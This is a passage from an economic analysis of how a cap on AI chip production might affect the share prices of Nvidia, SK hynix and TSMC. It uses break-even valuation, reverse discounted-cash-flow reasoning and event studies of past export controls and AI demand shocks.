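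A cap's base year could therefore matter more to shareholders than how strict it is in other ways. Legislators like to use existing figures, such as output in the last full year. This makes little difference in an ordinary industry, but Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $57 billion to $115.8 billion in a single year, and part of that rise must reflect more chips rather than higher prices. A law passed in late 2026 that froze output at its late 2025 level would force Nvidia to cut production deeply. Nvidia earned $1.30 a share in the October quarter of 2025, and profit would have to rise by 167% from that level to support a price of $139.

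A later base year would let producers make many more chips before the limit applies, which is a drawback for anyone who wants the cap for safety reasons. It would also give them a reason to produce as much as possible during the base year to secure a bigger allowance.

#### Orders that a cap could strand

Nvidia doesn't own the factories that make its chips, so it has to reserve parts and production lines well ahead. Its supply commitments reportedly total $390 billion. Nvidia's direct costs ran at about $117 billion a year in the October quarter, so these commitments would last more than three years if output stopped growing. Nvidia presumably made them because it expected to sell far more.

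Under a freeze at present output, Nvidia might persuade its suppliers to spread deliveries over a longer period. A ban on new accelerators would leave it with components it couldn't use. In the worst case, Nvidia would have to pay for all $390 billion of orders and get nothing of value from them, a loss of about $16 a share before tax. Investors who want 10% a year would need an extra $1.60 of yearly earnings to offset that, which would raise the December break-even figure from 29% to about 44%. If only a quarter of the orders were wasted, the loss would be $4 a share.

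These sums are large but smaller than the growth premium at the October peak. Much of the money would go to other chip producers. An investor who owns shares in all three companies would lose on Nvidia and recover part of the loss on TSMC and SK hynix. Nvidia would not have to pay at all if its contracts excuse a buyer when a new law forbids the product.

### Working backwards from a share price

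In an ordinary discounted cash flow analysis, an analyst forecasts the cash a company will produce and discounts it at the cost of equity to value the share. In a reverse analysis, the analyst starts from the market price and works out what forecast would justify it. Alfred Rappaport and Michael Mauboussin popularised the reverse method in their book *Expectations Investing*, first published in 2001. They take the consensus forecast of a company's sales growth, profit margin and investment, and calculate how many years it must hold for the discounted cash to add up to the share price.

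The break-even formula is a very simple analysis of this kind, in which growth is either zero or constant. Limiting how long growth lasts makes the formula more useful for studying a cap. Suppose Nvidia's earnings start at $10.80 a share, grow by 20% a year for some period, and then stay level permanently. At a 10% cost of equity, a little over five years of such growth would justify the October price, and about a year and a half would justify the early December price.

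A cap that took effect in two years would then remove none of the growth that a December buyer had paid for, but about three years of the growth that an October buyer had paid for. Advance notice is worth a lot to shareholders who expect growth to end soon anyway.

The calculation assumes that all profit is available to shareholders as cash, which is generous. In the October quarter, Nvidia returned $28.1 billion of its $65.3 billion profit to shareholders through dividends and buybacks. If it needs some of the rest to fund growth, that growth must last longer to justify the same share price.

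Reverse analysis can't show that the market's forecast is sensible, and careful analysts have been badly wrong about Nvidia. In June 2023, Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, estimated that a share was worth about $240 when it was trading at about $410. Nvidia has since split each share into ten, so his estimate equals about $24 today. The company now earns almost half that amount per share every year. Damodaran had assumed a large market for AI chips, but it grew far larger than he expected.

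A more serious difficulty here is that many different forecasts lead to the same price. Investors might pay $139 for a share because they are fairly confident of slow growth. They might also pay $139 because they see an even chance of a boom, in which the share is worth $228, and a bust, in which it is worth $50, since the average is $139. A cap would have very different effects under these two forecasts.

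Suppose the law freezes output and raises Nvidia's profit by 20%, so that a share is worth $130 as long as the boom continues. On the first view, shareholders lose 7%. On the second, the cap removes most of the gain from the boom but doesn't soften the bust, because a production limit has no effect when buyers don't want the chips. The average of $130 in the boom and $50 in the bust is $90, so shareholders lose 35%. To keep the share at $139, profit would have to rise by 29% on the first view, and by 111% during the boom on the second.

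I expect the second view is closer to the truth for a company whose shares have moved this much in two months. If so, the 29% figure is too low, perhaps by a wide margin. It is reliable only if the cap itself secures the higher profit, for instance by preventing the overbuilding that investors fear.

Some of the discount in Nvidia's share price comes from doubts about its accounts and leadership, which are unrelated to chip demand and which a cap would not change. If the company settled those doubts and the share price recovered, the break-even rise would go back up without any change in expected sales.

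### SK hynix and the fear of too much memory

SK hynix's operating profit for the third quarter of 2026 was 83.33 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion, a margin of 80%, as Nam (2026) reports in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*. Its net profit was only 39.8 trillion won. Tax explains only a quarter of the gap, although it normally explains most of the difference between operating and net profit.

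董's *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, a Chinese account of SK hynix's call with analysts on 28 October, gives the missing items. The company wrote down its investments by 22.9 trillion won and had currency losses of 11.6 trillion won as the won strengthened. After some smaller items, profit before tax was 50.7 trillion won. Tax was 10.9 trillion won, or about 21.5% of that profit.

The investment and currency losses are real, but they have little to do with what the company earns from selling memory, and there is no reason to expect losses of that size every quarter. Deducting tax at the same rate from operating profit gives about 65 trillion won for the quarter, or 262 trillion won a year. Multiplying the reported net profit by four would have given 159 trillion won.

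The correction changes the answer. The Business Times' *SK Hynix overtakes Samsung to become South Korea's most valuable company* (2026) puts SK hynix's market capitalisation at 2,080.4 trillion won on 22 June. Under a permanent freeze, profit would have to be 31% higher than the uncorrected figure to support that value, but could be 20% lower than the corrected figure and still support it.

Investors in June hadn't yet seen third-quarter results. The quarter then ending produced roughly 60 trillion won of operating profit, which is 190 trillion won a year after tax. On that basis the break-even rise was 10%, so shareholders were paying a small premium for growth, or none if their cost of equity was 9% or less.

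By the end of October, SK hynix's shares were trading at 3.1 times projected earnings for 2027, according to FactSet figures in MarketWatch's *SK Hynix delivered on third-quarter results* (2026). Part of the change since June comes from using a forecast for a more profitable year, but the ratio is still very low. At a 10% cost of equity, steady profits would justify a ratio of 10. At that rate, 3.1 would be right for a company whose profits were going to shrink by 22% every year after 2027, or for one that earned its 2027 profit for just under four years and then nothing.

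SK hynix says that the memory shortage will last through 2030. An investor who believes this could consider the October price about fair even while giving no value to anything the company does afterwards. Management told analysts that the shares were undervalued, and it plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026, including more than 60 trillion won of share purchases. 每日经济新闻's *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售！* (2026) reports that the company's US-traded shares fell by more than 5% on 4 December. The ratio therefore probably hasn't improved much unless analysts have also cut their forecasts.

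#### Would a cap help?

Memory makers have a long history of building too many factories when prices are high and then selling at a loss. The October ratio suggests that investors expect this to happen again. If a cap could prevent it, shareholders would gain even if profits were modest. At a 10% cost of equity, SK hynix would be worth its October price if it sustained only 31% of its forecast 2027 profit. With an operating margin of 80% and constant volume, its selling prices could fall 55% from their 2027 level before profit dropped that far.

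A cap on accelerators would worsen a memory glut, though, because memory makers would switch HBM lines back to ordinary memory. SK hynix might also have too few HBM buyers for the capacity it is adding. It expects its M15X plant to reach full capacity by the end of 2026, is preparing to open the first factory at a new site in Yongin, and plans to raise its capital spending significantly in 2027.

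Ordinary DRAM, the working memory used in computers and servers, is currently a good business to fall back on. SK hynix told analysts that higher HBM prices next year should narrow the profitability gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM, so ordinary DRAM must be more profitable now. But it earns so much partly because HBM takes up so many production lines, and its advantage would shrink as those lines returned to making ordinary DRAM.

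A cap on the number of chips would hurt SK hynix less, because it would encourage designers to put more memory in each one. It could also reverse the recent move, reportedly by some large customers, from 12-layer HBM stacks to eight-layer ones. SK hynix says these customers want to build as many accelerators as they can from a limited supply of HBM.

A limit on HBM output itself, or on new memory factories, would be much better for SK hynix's owners, because it would also restrict the company's competitors and would not reduce demand. Neither would be a cap on AI chips in the usual sense, but a regulator who wanted to count something easy to trace might choose HBM stacks, since only three companies make them in large numbers.

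SK hynix's long-term contracts would delay the effects of any cap. It has signed agreements, usually for five years, with 14 customers, including the largest cloud computing companies. The agreements cover more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. Prices can move only within an agreed range, and customers pay deposits. The lower end of that range would protect SK hynix if a cap reduced demand, at least while customers honoured the agreements. The upper end would stop it from charging much more if a cap made memory scarcer. Only about half of its output could then benefit fully from scarcity, so the price of that half would have to rise twice as much to produce the same profit.

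The company disputes that a glut is coming. It says that customers want more than twice what it can supply, and that its DRAM and HBM capacity is effectively sold out through 2029, counting orders still under negotiation. It also argues that building more factories won't necessarily produce more memory, because advanced products need more equipment and more steps for each unit. C.J. Muse, an analyst at the investment firm Cantor, says buyers of chipmaking equipment now wait one to two years for delivery, which limits how quickly anyone can expand.

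A shareholder who accepts these arguments should oppose a cap, because they imply that the shares are far underpriced and that profits will stay high for years without one. Shareholders who think the October price was about right have the most to gain from a limit on memory production.

### TSMC

TSMC earned NT$763 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 69% more than a year earlier. That was NT$29.43 a share, or $4.60 for each US-traded share, which represents five ordinary shares, according to 金融界's *台积电三季度业绩超预期创新高，魏哲家称全年美元营收预计增长约44%* (2026). At that rate, TSMC would earn $18.40 a year for each US-traded share.

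At a cost of equity of 10%, the no-growth value is $184, and the break-even profit rise goes up by ten percentage points for every $18.40 the share price is above that. The no-growth value is $230 at a cost of equity of 8% and $153 at 12%.

A share price of $300 would require a 63% rise in profit. TSMC keeps 58.7% of its revenue as operating profit, so it would have to raise all its prices by 37%. But it couldn't expect makers of phone chips to pay scarcity prices because of a cap on accelerators. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, brings in 68% of TSMC's revenue, so prices in that category would have to rise 54% to provide all the extra profit. The category also includes ordinary server processors, which a cap would presumably leave out, so AI chip prices would have to rise even more.

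TSMC's charges are a small part of what an AI company pays for an accelerator. Nvidia's direct costs total about 25 cents per dollar of its sales. Even if TSMC's bills made up all of that, a 54% increase in them would add less than 14 cents. When a cap makes accelerators scarce, a supplier in TSMC's position could raise its prices steeply without driving buyers away. The obstacle would be Nvidia's stronger bargaining position once TSMC had spare capacity.

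TSMC doesn't appear to charge as much as it could. In *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, 郑 (2026) reports chairman C.C. Wei's view that demand still far exceeds supply and that customers keep raising their orders. A company that wanted the highest possible profit this year would raise prices until demand no longer exceeded supply. TSMC is building factories instead, presumably because it values its customers' loyalty and expects to profit from them for decades. A cap would make this patience less rewarding and might lead TSMC to raise prices sooner.

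TSMC would have a lot of construction to reconsider under a cap. *台积电法说会*, 张's record of the company's call with analysts on 15 October, gives planned capital spending of $60 billion to $64 billion for 2026, about two thirds of run-rate profit. Analysts surveyed by Bloomberg expect an average of $75 billion in 2027. TSMC has nearly 20 factories under construction and expects annual capacity for its newest process to more than double in 2027. Its revenue in dollars should grow by about 44% in 2026.

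If the government announced a cap before TSMC had ordered the equipment, the company could avoid the spending, and the no-growth value already includes that saving. If the cap came after the spending, TSMC would have plants it didn't need. Writing off an entire year's investment of $62 billion would cost about $12 per US-traded share, compared with a growth premium of $116 at a share price of $300. Even though TSMC builds so much, its shareholders would lose far more from the missing profits than from the unused plants.

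TSMC might find it hard to fill idle lines with chips for phones and computers now, since Wei told analysts that higher component prices and an uncertain economy were hurting demand for consumer products. Memory is one of the components that have risen in price. A cap on AI chips could free memory for other uses and lower its price, which would hurt SK hynix but make phones cheaper to build and so help TSMC fill its lines.

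## How chip shares reacted to export controls

No AI chip output cap is in force anywhere, so the closest evidence of how chip shares would react to one comes from export controls. Since 2022 the American government has repeatedly stopped Nvidia from selling its better chips to China, and has reversed its decisions several times. Nvidia's shares fell by 2% to 8% on the first trading day after each of the main restrictions from 2022 to 2025, and rose by 2% to 4% when the government relaxed one. But shares move every day for many reasons, so these figures need adjusting before we can learn much from them.

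### Separating the news from the rest of the market

Most event studies make this adjustment with the market model. The researcher takes a quiet period before the news, often 100 trading days or more, and fits a straight line through the share's daily returns and the market's:

expected return = *α* + *β* × market return

Here *β* measures how strongly the share moves with the market, and *α* is its average daily drift, which is usually close to zero. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days, called the event window.

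On the evening of 15 April 2025, Nvidia disclosed that it would need a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker AI chip designed to comply with earlier rules. The next day its shares fell 6.9%, while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 2.2%. Nvidia's *β*, the sensitivity of its share price to market moves, was roughly 2 in those years, so the market's fall would account for a drop of about 4.5%, leaving an abnormal return of about −2.4%.

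The one-day estimate is probably too small. Nvidia makes up a large part of the S&P 500, so its bad news dragged the index down, and some investors will have sold other technology shares because of the H20 rule. Nvidia dropped about 6% in after-hours trading on the evening of the disclosure, before most of the next day's other news. The estimated effect of the announcement is therefore 2.4% over a one-day window and about 6% over a one-hour window.

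Measuring share prices over a short window around an announcement excludes unrelated news but misses any reaction to earlier leaks. The Biden administration published its limits on chip sales to most of the world on Monday 13 January 2025, after newspapers had described the plan the week before. Nvidia's shares fell 3% on the Friday in between, but a strong American jobs report pushed the whole market down that day. A window long enough to include the leak therefore includes the effect of the jobs report too.

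Sometimes no choice of window can separate the effect of export controls from that of other news. On 12 November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after a scandal. *It's a Really, Really Bad Day for Nvidia* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the shares opened more than 14% lower, then recovered to a loss of about 7%. Other technology shares also sank and rebounded that day (The New Indian Express, *Markets whiplashed as Huang quits Nvidia*, 2026), so an index of them would be a poor benchmark. The government announced new export restrictions on Monday 16 November, and Nvidia published its quarterly results the next day. By 20 November the share price had fallen 22% in six trading days, from about $160 on the morning of the resignation to $125.53. AI shares were falling generally during this period, and it would be a mistake to attribute any particular part of Nvidia's fall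 to the export rule.

### Suppliers of blacklisted Chinese companies

Averaging over many companies and dates is more reliable, because unrelated good and bad news tends to cancel out. The largest such study is *Securing Technological Leadership?* by Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It looks at what happens to an American company when the US government blacklists one of its Chinese customers.

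The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, keeps three lists of foreign organisations that American companies may supply only under restrictions. For the strictest lists, a supplier needs a licence, which is usually refused. Crosignani and colleagues collected by hand the 732 Chinese organisations on the three lists and used a commercial database of supply relationships to find their American suppliers. Their share-price sample contains 250 events between 2010 and 2022, involving 156 suppliers. Some suppliers appear more than once because they had several blacklisted customers or because the government later added more of a customer's subsidiaries.

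For each event, they estimated the share's normal behaviour from 150 to 50 trading days before the announcement, then measured abnormal returns from 10 trading days before it to 20 days after. They used two models devised by the economists Eugene Fama and Kenneth French instead of the simple market model. The first also accounts for differences in returns between small and large companies and between cheap and expensive shares. The second adds differences in profitability and investment.

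In the ten days before the announcement, the suppliers' estimated abnormal return was −0.6%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The average abnormal loss was 2.5%. Most of the drop came in the first few days after the announcement, and the shares did not recover within the 20 days. The loss averaged $857 million of market capitalisation per supplier, or about $130 billion for all 156. The study first appeared in April 2024 as *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, and the estimates are unchanged in the February 2025 version.

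The sample covers many industries. Liberty Street Economics' *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (2024) explains that most of the suppliers make electronics or industrial machinery, and many of the blacklisted customers are in telecommunications or transport. The sample also ends in 2022, before AI accelerators became a very large business. The 2.5% is therefore an estimate for a typical American exporter that loses a Chinese customer, and it can't be used to predict how much Nvidia would lose from a particular chip rule.

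Allen (2021), in the earlier and narrower study *Do Targeted Trade Sanctions Against Chinese Technology Companies Affect US Firms?*, found a very similar result. When the United States sanctioned Chinese technology companies, their American suppliers' shares fell by 2.2% after adjusting for risk, and suppliers with closer ties to the sanctioned companies lost more. General worry about trade with China would have hurt loosely connected suppliers about as much, so this pattern makes it less likely that such worry explains the results of both studies.

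#### A large fall in profit and a small fall in price

Crosignani and colleagues also followed the suppliers' accounts for three years. Compared with similar exporters, the suppliers' revenue fell 8.6%, and their operating profit fell by a quarter of its average level. Their shares lost only a tenth of the roughly 25% they should have lost if investors had expected profits to stay a quarter lower permanently.

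Investors may have expected the damage to be temporary, or they may have anticipated it. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a 2026 working paper from the US Census Bureau, reports that the share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024, so another listing would not have been a great surprise. The two estimates also cover slightly different groups of suppliers. The profit figures exclude 17 suppliers whose shares reacted more strongly to a later listing than to the first, which tilts the sample towards those the first listing hit hard.

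The suppliers cut their workforces by 6.6% but did not significantly cut their capital spending. Crosignani and colleagues take this as a sign that the controls hurt short-term profits more than long-term opportunities. On that reading, the controls reduced current earnings but left most of the growth premium in share prices intact. A cap on output would mainly reduce the growth premium, so the modest 2.5% loss under the controls gives shareholders little reason to expect a small loss from a cap.

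### The rules on AI chips

The table shows Nvidia's share price on the first trading day after each major announcement about its sales abroad, or on the same day if the news came during trading. The last column makes the crude assumption that *α* is zero and *β* is 2 for every announcement.

| Trading day | News | Nvidia | S&P 500 | Rough abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2022 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell its two best accelerators to China | −7.7% | +0.3% | −8.3% |
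| 7 October 2022 | Broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment | −8.0% | −2.8% | −2.4% |
| 17 October 2023 | Controls extended to the weaker chips that Nvidia had designed for China | −4.7% | 0.0% | −4.7% |
| 13 January 2025 | Limits on sales to most countries (the "diffusion rule") | −2.0% | +0.2% | −2.3% |
| 16 April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | −6.9% | −2.2% | −2.4% |
| 7 May 2025 | Reports that the Trump administration will repeal the diffusion rule | +3.1% | +0.4% | +2.2% |
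| 15 July 2025 | Nvidia says the government will license the H20 after all | +4.0% | −0.4% | +4.8% |
| 8 December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the more powerful H200, in return for 25% of the revenue | +1.7% | −0.3% | +2.4% |

Nvidia's shares often move 2% or 3% in a day for reasons unrelated to the overall market. Of the eight abnormal returns, only the September 2022 fall is clearly larger than this normal variation, though the October 2023 and July 2025 moves are probably larger too. But all eight have the expected sign, and the chance of that would be about 1 in 256 if the announcements had no effect.

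Before the adjustment, the shares appear to have lost more from the H20 ban in April than they regained in July. After the adjustment, the gain is twice the loss, although the after-hours drop of 6% suggests that the table understates the April loss. The diffusion rule's effects look more symmetrical, with shareholders losing about 2% when it arrived and regaining about 2% when they heard it would be withdrawn.

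#### October 2022

The controls of 7 October 2022 were the broadest of these rules and affected all three companies. They restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of the machines needed to make them.

The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks 30 chip companies, fell 6% that Friday and another 3% by midday on Monday, according to Fortune (2022). By then Nvidia was 11% below its Thursday close, and Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking machinery, was down 10%. Some of these falls came from news unrelated to China. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, had warned on Thursday evening that its sales were far below forecast, and Friday's jobs report made investors fear higher interest rates.

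Nvidia did only about two percentage points worse than the chip index. Comparing it with the index removes the effect of the bad news about chip demand, but also part of the rule's effect, because many companies in the index were subject to the same rule.

Zou (2022) reports in *China's Semiconductor Stocks in a Tailspin After U.S. Tightened Export Controls* that TSMC's shares fell 8.33% on Tuesday 11 October, cutting its market value by about NT$950 billion ($30 billion). The Taiwanese market had been closed on Monday, so TSMC's shareholders were reacting to two days of falling chip shares at once. TSMC's drop was about the same as the index's total loss by then.

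The fall is hard to explain by direct losses alone. China brought in about 8% of TSMC's revenue at the time, and most of those sales were still legal. TSMC also received a one-year exemption for its factory in Nanjing, according to S&P Global. The Asia Business Daily's *TSMC Stock Plummets Over 7%* quotes the research firm TrendForce, which was more worried about future orders for TSMC's two most advanced production processes. Some shareholders may have been pricing in that lost growth, while others were probably selling chip shares in general.

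SK hynix's position was more mixed. It has factories in China that need American machinery, and S&P Global notes that it also got a one-year grace period. But the same rule kept that machinery from Chinese memory makers, who were trying to take SK hynix's customers, so the company stood to gain from the limit on their output. Chae Minsook, an analyst at Korea Investment & Securities quoted by The Vibes (2022), expected the rule to make chip manufacturing difficult for China, since most of the equipment comes from the United States and its allies.

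#### The rules of 2026

After Trump's decision on the H200, the debate shifted from whether Nvidia could sell to China to how much it could sell. In November 2026 the US government targeted Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) reports that the rule aims to stop them from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Nvidia also stopped selling certain data centre chips to China, according to the German news report *Nvidia-Sanktionen* (2026). Losing overseas data centres as customers could matter more to shareholders than losing direct Chinese sales, which had already shrunk, but the rule's effect on share prices can't be separated from that of the resignation four days earlier.

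### Comparing the loss with the sales at risk

When Nvidia disclosed the first licence requirement in August 2022, it said the rule might affect about $400 million of its expected sales for the quarter, equivalent to $1.6 billion a year. Its market capitalisation fell by about $29 billion the next day, 18 times that annual figure. The size of the fall alone does not show that investors had given up on a great deal of future growth.

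The comparison is unfair because a share price reflects expected sales over many years. Nvidia was worth about 16 times its yearly sales at the time, so permanently losing a typical part of its business should lower its value by about 16 times that part's yearly sales. A loss of 18 times yearly sales isn't much more than that.

Percentages give a better test. Let *s* be the part of a company's profit that comes from the forbidden customers. If investors expect to lose that business together with all its future growth, and the business would have grown as fast as the rest, the share price should fall by *s*. If they expect to lose only the present profit from those customers, and the company's growth was going to come from elsewhere, the fall should be smaller:

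fall in price = *s* × (no-growth value ÷ share price)

A fall close to this second figure means that the share price kept its growth premium. A fall close to *s* means that it lost the part of the premium that came from those customers. A fall larger than *s* suggests that investors expect further trouble, such as a wider rule.

| Announcement | Part of sales at risk (*s*) | Expected fall if only present profit goes | Expected fall if growth goes too | Abnormal fall |
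|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 7% | 1.4% | 7% | 8% |
| October 2023 | 15–20% | 3–4% | 15–20% | 5% |
| April 2025 | 13% | 4% | 13% | 2–6% |

These figures are based on a cost of equity of 10% and the assumption that sales to China were as profitable as other sales. Earnings are run-rate for 2023 and 2025, but for 2022 they are the total for the previous four quarters, because a large write-down had depressed the latest quarter. For 2022, the share of sales at risk is $400 million out of a forecast $5.9 billion. For 2023, it comes from Nvidia's statement that China and the other affected countries provided 20% to 25% of its data centre revenue. For 2025, it is China's share of all Nvidia's sales in the previous financial year, which slightly overstates the H20's share.

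In September 2022, the share price fell as if the company had lost its Chinese business and the growth expected from it, plus a little more. The extra fall may have reflected fear of further controls, which arrived five weeks later. This is the best evidence from any chip rule that investors will mark down a share for sales a company has not yet made, though it comes from one day's trading in one share.

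The two later falls, by contrast, were close to what shareholders would lose if only the present profits disappeared, even though far more of Nvidia's business was at stake. Perhaps investors had already allowed for tighter rules, or expected the US government to back down, as it did over the H20 within three months. The explanation most relevant to a cap is that by 2023 Nvidia couldn't make enough accelerators to meet demand, so it could sell chips barred from China to customers elsewhere.

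### What happened to the companies afterwards

Nvidia's later sales fit that explanation. In August 2022 it expected $5.9 billion of revenue for the quarter. In November 2026 it forecast $130 billion for its next quarter, assuming it would sell no data centre computing products to China. Investors who sold in September 2022 because of the lost Chinese business were right about the loss but missed a large rise in the share price.

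Research spending also held up. *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, looked at the 30 companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index in September 2024 and used their statements to investors to identify which ones the October 2022 controls had affected. Affected companies spent 68% more on research in the two years after the controls than in the two years before, while the others spent 27% more. After the 2019 restrictions on sales to Huawei, spending in both groups had grown by about 30%.

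This doesn't show that export controls encourage research. As CSIS points out, the 2022 controls were aimed at the chips used to build AI data centres, so the affected companies were almost by definition best placed to profit from the AI boom. The sample may also be skewed, because a chipmaker that shrank badly after 2022 might have dropped out of the index by September 2024. The figures do show that the controls didn't do enough harm to outweigh the boom.

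The New York Fed researchers found a worse result because the suppliers they studied had no such boom to offset their losses. In the three years after a listing, those suppliers did not find replacement customers in the United States or in friendly countries. They also gave up more Chinese business than the law required. The rate at which they dropped Chinese customers who were not on any list rose by 50% to 75%, and they formed 60% to 68% fewer new relationships in China. They may have feared that unlisted customers would pass the goods on or be blacklisted next.

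Nvidia may now be heading the same way. In November 2026 its board set up a standing committee on national security and export controls, according to *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026) in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. Zhang Xiaorong, director of a technology research institute in Beijing, told the newspaper that the committee lowers Nvidia's political risk but could lead the company to restrict itself and lose its competitive edge. An output cap would give Nvidia less reason for this kind of caution, because a company can count its chips much more easily than it can trace where they end up.

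### What carries over to an output cap

An export control tends to lower chip prices because it removes buyers, whereas an output cap tends to raise them because it reduces supply. The two policies also affect rival suppliers differently. Crosignani and colleagues show that after the United States blacklists a Chinese company, that company finds new Chinese suppliers and buys more from its existing suppliers in other countries. For instance, when Chinese chipmakers could not get American machines, they bought more from the Dutch company ASML, until the Dutch government restricted those sales too. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* (Liu, Ruan and Zheng, 2025) reports preliminary results in which American suppliers' shares fall when a customer is blacklisted, while Chinese suppliers' shares rise.

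Export controls can harm a domestic industry for decades. The Center for European Policy Analysis blames heavy-handed controls in the 1980s for driving American machine-tool makers out of business and leaving the country dependent on foreign suppliers. Shareholders in an American chip company can reasonably fear that an export control will build up a competitor. A cap would remove that fear if it bound every producer in the world, but not if only the United States and its allies adopted it. In the second case, the export-control evidence would apply more directly.

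Because of these differences, the falls in the tables are a poor guide to the size of a cap's effect. They overstate the harm in one respect, because an export control doesn't create the scarcity that could raise prices and make up for lost sales under a cap. They also understate it, because a cap would leave no spare chips to redirect, whereas a producer facing export controls can avoid much of the harm by selling the same chips to someone else. This is easiest when accelerators are scarce, as they have been for most of the period since 2023.

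The amounts at stake also differ. The rules on China put 7% to 20% of Nvidia's sales at risk. A permanent freeze would put its entire growth premium at risk, which was 56% of the share price at the October 2026 peak and 22% in early December. Scaling up a 5% fall in the share price therefore can't show how investors would react to a freeze, especially when higher chip prices might replace some of the lost value.

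Investors respond to legal limits on chip sales within days, and usually within hours, so they would react to a cap before it showed up in a company's accounts. They also pay more for a share when a limit is lifted. Nvidia's gains in May, July and December 2025 went to everyone who held the shares at the time, including people who had bought after the restrictions were imposed and so had lost nothing from them. This supports the view that someone who buys a share takes on the seller's interest in repeal.

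The September 2022 fall is weaker evidence, but it suggests that shareholders can react to the loss of future sales as strongly as the valuation formula predicts. We cannot learn from any export control whether a higher price for the remaining chips would reassure them.

One decision in 2025 came closer to limiting production. On 29 August, the American government said it would withdraw the standing permission that let SK hynix and its South Korean rival Samsung bring American equipment into their Chinese factories. These factories make a large part of the two companies' ordinary memory. Without new equipment they would gradually have fallen behind, and global memory supply would have been lower than expected. Samsung and SK hynix are two of the three big producers, so investors who thought scarcity would raise profits might have expected their shares to rise.

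SK hynix's shares fell by nearly 5% on the next trading day, and Samsung's fell too. The controls may not explain the whole fall, because Nvidia had dropped 3% on the Friday and pulled other chip shares down with it. The two companies also risked being left with expensive factories that they couldn't modernise, which a cap on new production need not involve. Their American competitor Micron would have benefited from any higher prices without facing that risk. Still, investors sold shares in the two companies even though the threat to their future output could also have made memory scarcer and raised its price.

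## How chip shares moved on news about future AI demand

Chipmakers' shares have reacted much more strongly to news that AI companies everywhere may want fewer chips than to export controls. An export control closes one market to a chipmaker, while such news affects almost all the future sales priced into its shares. Nvidia's shares fell 17% on one day in January 2025 and 9% on one day in November 2026, although its sales were at record levels both times.

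### DeepSeek

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published V3, a language model that performed about as well as leading American ones. Its technical report put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, for 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips running for just under two months. That figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and was based on an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per chip. On 20 January 2025 the company released R1, which works through a problem step by step before answering and performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public model of that kind.

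Investors sold a week later, after DeepSeek's app had reached the top of Apple's American download chart. Nvidia's shares fell from $142.62 to $118.42 on Monday 27 January, and the company lost nearly $600 billion of market capitalisation, then the largest one-day loss any company had suffered.

Investors seem to have reasoned that if a good model needed far fewer chips than they had thought, AI companies would buy fewer. Other share prices that day fit this explanation. Broadcom, which helps Google and others design their own AI chips, fell 17%, and TSMC's US-traded shares fell 13%. Vistra and Constellation, which investors had bought in the hope that they would sell electricity to data centres, fell by more than a fifth. But Apple and Meta, which stood to gain from cheaper AI, rose by 3% and 2%.

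Nvidia's current earnings had not changed. Its financial quarter had ended the day before, and a month later it reported revenue of $39.3 billion for that quarter, 78% more than a year earlier. Based on the latest earnings available to investors at the time and a 10% cost of equity, the no-growth value of a share was about $31. The growth premium before the fall was therefore about $111, and the $24 fall removed roughly a fifth of it in a day.

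Some people in the industry drew the opposite conclusion, that if AI became cheaper, people might use so much more of it that total demand for chips would rise. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, cited the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Models like R1 also need more computing for each answer. Within two weeks Alphabet and Amazon announced plans to invest about $75 billion and $100 billion in 2025, much of it in AI data centres.

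Nvidia's shares rose 9% the day after the DeepSeek crash and were back at about $140 by 20 February. Tariffs and the H20 rule then pushed them below $100 in April, and they passed their pre-crash price in June. Investors had been wrong about demand, and the share price recovered once they saw the orders. Under an output cap, a similar surprise would raise only the price of chips, because producers could not sell more chips.

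### The autumn 2026 sell-off

The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, reached its record close on 6 October 2026. It had several bad days before Democrats won both houses of Congress and a number of governorships on 3 November. Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*, counts 41 ballot measures on slowing data-centre construction, most of which passed.

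The overall market rose on Wednesday 4 November, but Nvidia fell 3% and Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment for data centres, fell 13%. The worry had spread by Thursday, when the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, Nvidia 9% and the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index 12%, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk around 30% of the data centre capacity due to open in America in 2028.

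Chip shares also fell for reasons other than the election. Higher interest rates had already made it harder for smaller cloud companies to borrow, and investors doubted whether the enormous spending on AI would pay off. Conlon, Leask and colleagues (2026) report in *Nasdaq plummets into correction territory, Dow slides more than 1,000 points* that Qualcomm, another chipmaker, fell 13% after a weak earnings forecast, which will have pulled the chip index down further.

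A standard event study would understate the effect of this news on Nvidia because, as with the H20 rule, the news also lowered the market index. The S&P 500 was down 3.8% by early afternoon on Thursday, even though four of its eleven sectors rose. At a *β* of 2, that accounts for all but about 1.4 points of Nvidia's 9% fall, so the study would find almost no effect. It would also understate the effect of an output cap, which would affect the whole AI industry at once.

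Investors can also be slow to react to news. DeepSeek's V3 report had been public for a month, and R1 for a week, before Nvidia's shares crashed. Investors knew the main election results on Wednesday but did most of their selling on Thursday. The first day's trading after a cap became law might therefore show only a fraction of the cap's effect.

#### SK hynix, TSMC and Broadcom

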